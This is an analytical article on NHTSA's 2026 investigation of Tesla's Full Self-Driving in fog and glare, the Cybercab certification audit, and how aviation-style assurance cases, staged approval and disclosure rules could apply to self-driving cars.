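NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD in poor visibility initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles and four known crashes. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA must carry out such an analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, and NHTSA is reviewing six more that may be related, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that one of the nine crashes killed a pedestrian.

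The main finding is that, in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. An alert that late is nearly useless, since even the well-practised drivers in the simulated fog took about two seconds to touch a control. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

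Failing to detect that an image is washed out is a processing fault, but the published findings don't show whether the inputs were also inadequate. If the vehicle ahead was visible in the images and the software failed to detect it, better software might have prevented the crash. If glare had hidden the vehicle, the car needed another kind of sensor or a lower speed.

Tesla created its degradation detection system in 2021, when it began phasing out radar. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the system. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

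Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. This implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. Nine crashes are too few to establish a percentage. If they were a random sample of such crashes, the share that the update might affect could be from about 7% to 70%.

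The nine crashes probably aren't a random sample. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA learned of seven of the crashes from the media or from reports that makers must file under a standing order, and of the other two from Tesla. The count therefore depends heavily on how well Tesla can find its own crashes.

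NHTSA had already opened a separate audit of late reports. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. Tesla should have reported most of them within one or five days of learning of them. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

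### What the 24 requests cover

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests for information. Most fit under the questions about inputs, processing and outputs, but the largest group concerns drivers.

| Subject | Requests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 3, 4, 6, 8 | Detection range in fog, smoke and glare; what each sensor has contributed since 2020 |
| Processing | 5, 7, 15, 16, 17 | The logic for detecting poor visibility; training examples; error counts; thresholds |
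| Outputs | 2, 9 | Monthly mileage in each driving mode; data and video from each crash |
| Drivers | 12, 13, 14, 18 to 24 | Public statements, alerts, acceptable activities at the wheel, likely misuse |
| Several of these | 1, 10, 11 | A list of vehicles; all relevant tests; all relevant design changes |

NHTSA asks Tesla how far away FSD can detect other vehicles, and how accurately it measures their relative speed, in each condition. If Tesla has no measurements or comparable test data, it has to explain how it expects performance to differ from that in clear air, and why. An admission that nobody had measured the detection range in fog would be informative, because a maker needs that range to calculate a safe speed.

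NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency thinks the document is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras, though the title alone is poor evidence of what it concludes. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, and NHTSA asked which cars use it and what tests support it.

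The most useful processing request covers two versions of the software that detects poor visibility. For each version, Tesla has to give the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and ten random examples of each condition that triggers the system. It also has to give the threshold and the number of correct alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the software correctly gave no alert.

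The regulator needs four counts from the maker: correct alerts, false alerts, missed cases of poor visibility, and cases where the system correctly gave no alert. Poor visibility is rare, so a maker could truthfully advertise a low false-alarm rate even if most of the system's alerts were false.

NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had increased missed detections. Outsiders can notice that a car brakes for shadows less often, but they can't easily find out whether it also misses more real hazards.

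NHTSA counts any crash in which Tesla's FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over five seconds before it. But the agency asked for mileage by month, model and driving mode, not by weather, so Tesla's answers won't give a crash rate for poor visibility. Tesla can't reliably count foggy miles with software that may fail to recognise fog, so someone would have to match the cars' locations to weather records.

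### What Tesla told drivers

Ten of the requests concern drivers, which makes sense because the system depends on them to catch its mistakes. NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, and asked whether each one matches what FSD can do or implies that it can do more. In one, Musk wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

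A system can keep steering in fog without being safe there. A driver who reads that it can operate in fog may think she can relax in conditions where she should be watching.

NHTSA also asked about a change to the alert that tells drivers FSD is degraded. In 2024, Tesla changed its colour from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking away can still hear a chime, so the change probably made the alert easier to miss. It may have been justified if most of the alerts were false, because a loud warning could have taught drivers to ignore it. The error counts would help to settle this, and NHTSA asked for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

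Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on the crashes, the radar document and needless braking. Tesla had said it needed more time to find and compile the material. The extension didn't cover the answers on detection ranges, training data or the changed alert. Failing to answer fully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, so this one would be finished by September 2027.

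### Who approves what

An investigation like this begins after people have crashed. Approval rules determine how much evidence a maker has to produce beforehand, and to whom.

| Route | Who decides | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | The maker, though NHTSA may check afterwards | The car meets each federal standard |
| UN and EU type approval | A national authority, before sale | The design passes an audit and tests |
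| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The government, before the car may drive itself | The car can drive safely and legally with nobody watching the road |
| Civil aviation | An aviation authority, before service | Stronger evidence for more dangerous failures |

In the US, according to NHTSA, the agency sets standards, makers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates if a vehicle appears not to comply. This process is quick, and it works well when a standard has a clear test that anyone can repeat, such as measuring stopping distance.

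It works less well for Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put the first few into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 after certifying that they met all applicable standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of that certification, which covers about 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026). A week later, the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath (*NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, Lambert, 2026). One concerns a rule that a foot control must operate the brakes.

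Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a driverless car. The argument makes some sense, because a brake pedal is no use if nobody is there to press it, and NHTSA is revising its standards on brake pedals and mirrors. But the agency says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes.

Tesla could also have asked for an exemption. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, applied in August 2025 for a two-year exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026). NHTSA approved a limited commercial service in July 2026 (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026). Tesla wants to build millions of Cybercabs, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) notes that an exemption would limit production.

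A passenger won't learn much about the Cybercab's driving from the outcome of this audit. Tesla could show that the car satisfies every disputed rule about pedals and mirrors without revealing how far away it can detect a lorry in fog.

Under type approval, a national authority examines a design before the maker can sell it, and the maker must then build cars that match the approved design. UN Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems that leave the driver responsible. The authority audits the maker's safety analysis and tests the system, and the maker must keep monitoring the system in use. The Dutch authority approved Tesla's FSD under this regulation in April 2026. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that an EU-wide vote was likely in October.

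An authority that can refuse approval has more leverage than one that must justify a recall, and it can ask for missing tests before anyone is at risk. But requiring approval causes delay, and an approval is hard to keep valid when software updates keep changing the design.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to cars that drive themselves without a person monitoring them, so it wouldn't authorise FSD in its supervised form. Safety principles under the Act must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, which is stricter than the standard of the average driver. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and withholding safety information from the government can be a crime. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think a car drives itself when it doesn't. In 2025, the government said it aimed to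 implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### How aviation matches evidence to severity

Aviation authorities first ask how bad a failure could be. The answer determines how rare the failure must be and how much work goes into checking the software. The table uses the software standard DO-178C and the usual limits for large aircraft.

| Worst effect of the failure | Maximum frequency | Software objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
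|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | 26 | 2 |
| Major: much more work, or discomfort | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 | 30 |

The number of objectives hardly changes between the last two rows, but the number that need an independent check rises by two-thirds. Tests also become more thorough, and at the highest level engineers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program slows a vehicle when it detects fog or when its detection range is below 50 metres, three tests are enough: one with only fog, one with only a short range and one with neither.

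These objectives concern how engineers develop and check the software, because nobody can test for a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Meeting them all doesn't prove that the software achieves that rate. The objectives also fit neural networks badly, since a test can exercise every line of a network's code without revealing what the network has learned.

The method depends on rating the severity of each failure correctly. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly counter it. On that assumption, a single sensor seemed acceptable. A carmaker could make the same mistake by rating a failure to detect fog as minor because the driver is supposed to be watching.

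### A small assurance case for fog

UL 4600 requires an assurance case, a structured safety argument in which a critic can look for the weakest step. Suppose a maker claims that its car is safer than a careful driver when a vehicle has stopped ahead on a foggy motorway. Suppose a careful driver hits the stopped vehicle in one of every 100 such encounters. The maker might support its claim with these four others, in which the results are invented for illustration.

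| Claim | Evidence | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises that fog has shortened its view | No misses in 3,000 encounters with fog, checked against roadside instruments | 0.1% |
| It slows enough to stop within its detection range | A proof of the speed rule, and no dangerous overestimates of range in 3,000 comparisons | 0.1% |
| It detects a stopped vehicle within that range | No misses in 1,500 runs on a foggy test track | 0.2% |
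| The brakes are as strong as the speed rule assumes | No shortfalls in 3,000 stops on wet roads | 0.1% |

If all four claims hold, the car stops in time. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the bounds, 0.5%, even if the failures aren't independent. The car should therefore hit the stopped vehicle in at most one encounter in 200, which is half the human rate. Each bound comes from the rule of three and has 95% confidence, so the maker can be at least 80% confident in all four together.

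One bad result wouldn't ruin this case. If the car had failed to recognise fog once in the 3,000 encounters, the first bound would rise to about 0.16% and the total to 0.56%. Finding that the fog on the test track was easier to see through than real fog would be much more damaging, because the 0.2% would then not apply to motorways and the maker would have no figure to replace it.

The case's four claims also leave out the risk that a car will be hit from behind when it slows down in fog. A reviewer could therefore check every row, find no mistakes and still approve a dangerous car.

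The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for Britain's Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which the contractor completed in 2005. The next year, a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan after leaking fuel caught fire, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe.

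The usual remedy is independent challenge, in which someone with no stake in approval tries to show the system is unsafe. In the fog example, the challenger might choose different places to test the car, repeat the track runs with water on the cameras, and look for missing claims before checking the existing ones. Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser in the Nimrod case for failing to do its job properly. A challenger therefore needs access to the data, enough time and a reason to find problems. Someone who depends on the maker for future work may lack that reason.

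Regulators can ask for information that a company has little reason to include when making the case for its own product. For example, NHTSA asked Tesla for a list of the conditions that FSD cannot recognise.

### Extending authority in stages

Even a good assurance case may be wrong about conditions in which nobody has used the system. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem when airlines wanted to fly twin-engine aircraft across oceans. For decades, US rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed. From 1985, regulators allowed those whose engines had proved reliable enough in service to fly up to 120 minutes away, and later 180 minutes or more.

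| Furthest from an airport, on one engine | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Chance that the other engine also fails on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 18,000 |

The last column assumes independent failures and the longest permitted diversion. The maximum allowed shutdown rate falls as the distance grows, so the risk during a diversion doesn't rise. The rules also limit the same mechanic's work on both engines during one visit, because one person could make the same mistake on both.

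Regulators tracked engine shutdowns, which are fairly common and usually harmless, because losses of aircraft were much too rare to measure. The stages were also flexible. In 1995, for example, US regulators let the Boeing 777 fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service, because its tests had been unusually thorough.

A regulator could treat fog in the same way. It might first let a car drive itself when visibility is above 200 metres, then above 100, and finally above 50. To move to the next stage, the fleet might have to recognise fog 3,000 times in a row. A fleet that met fog 100 times a day could do this in a month, whereas comparing death rates would take years.

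Self-driving cars differ from aircraft engines in two important ways. First, a pilot will almost certainly notice an engine shutdown, but a car that fails to recognise fog won't record the failure, so someone has to check its recordings against another source. Second, an engine runs much the same in its third hour away from an airport as in its second, but a camera has a harder task at 50 metres of visibility than at 100. Success at one stage is therefore weaker evidence about the next for a car than for an engine, and the regulator should ask for track tests in the denser fog before it extends permission.

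Regulators who grant approval in stages also need to be able to withdraw it. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial service. In October 2023, about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the state suspended the company's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

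### Evidence that the public can't see

Most of the evidence in these cases is secret. In August 2025, Tesla answered NHTSA's questions in the visibility inquiry but considered its entire response confidential, so there is no public version (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). When Tesla answered the order about the Cybercab, it publicly filed only one sentence, stating that the entire file was confidential business information (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026).

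Crash reports can be almost as uninformative. Popa describes two crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona, in which a Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit the stopped cars, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and the field about the system's operating area. The cars might have braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped because the driver had stopped responding. Each cause would need a different fix, and the redacted descriptions might have shown which was right.

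The Dutch authority may have examined FSD more thoroughly before approval than NHTSA did, but Dutch drivers, like American ones, can't read the regulator's reasoning. The authority sealed its review at Tesla's request, on the grounds that it contained commercial secrets.

In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla says that publishing data on eight crashes would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing details of its software, what data its cars capture and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. Three months earlier, Tesla had asked to keep data on 22 incidents confidential, in another *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025).

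Some of this argument is reasonable. A rival could benefit from Tesla's code or data-labelling methods. Publishing internal investigations might also discourage companies from investigating frankly, and NTSB reports are kept out of lawsuits for a similar reason. But the argument is weak for detection ranges, because a rival can buy a Tesla and measure them. It is also hard to see how a rival would benefit from knowing which software version was running in a fatal crash.

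A regulator can protect real secrets without hiding all the evidence. Under NHTSA's rules, companies must already submit a public version with only the confidential parts removed, and justify what they withhold. The agency could refuse confidentiality claims that cover whole documents without good reason. It could also publish a standard set of results for every maker, such as detection range in fog and the share of foggy scenes that the software recognises. If NHTSA measured these itself, the results wouldn't be the maker's secrets.

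Until then, people have to decide what to infer when a maker withholds its results. Suppose 80% of makers with good results would withhold them, compared with 95% of makers with bad results. Someone who put the chance of bad results at 50% should raise it only to 54% after learning that the maker had withheld them. Secrecy is therefore weak evidence that a system is dangerous. But the driver still has no measured detection range for her car, and she should choose her speed in fog accordingly.
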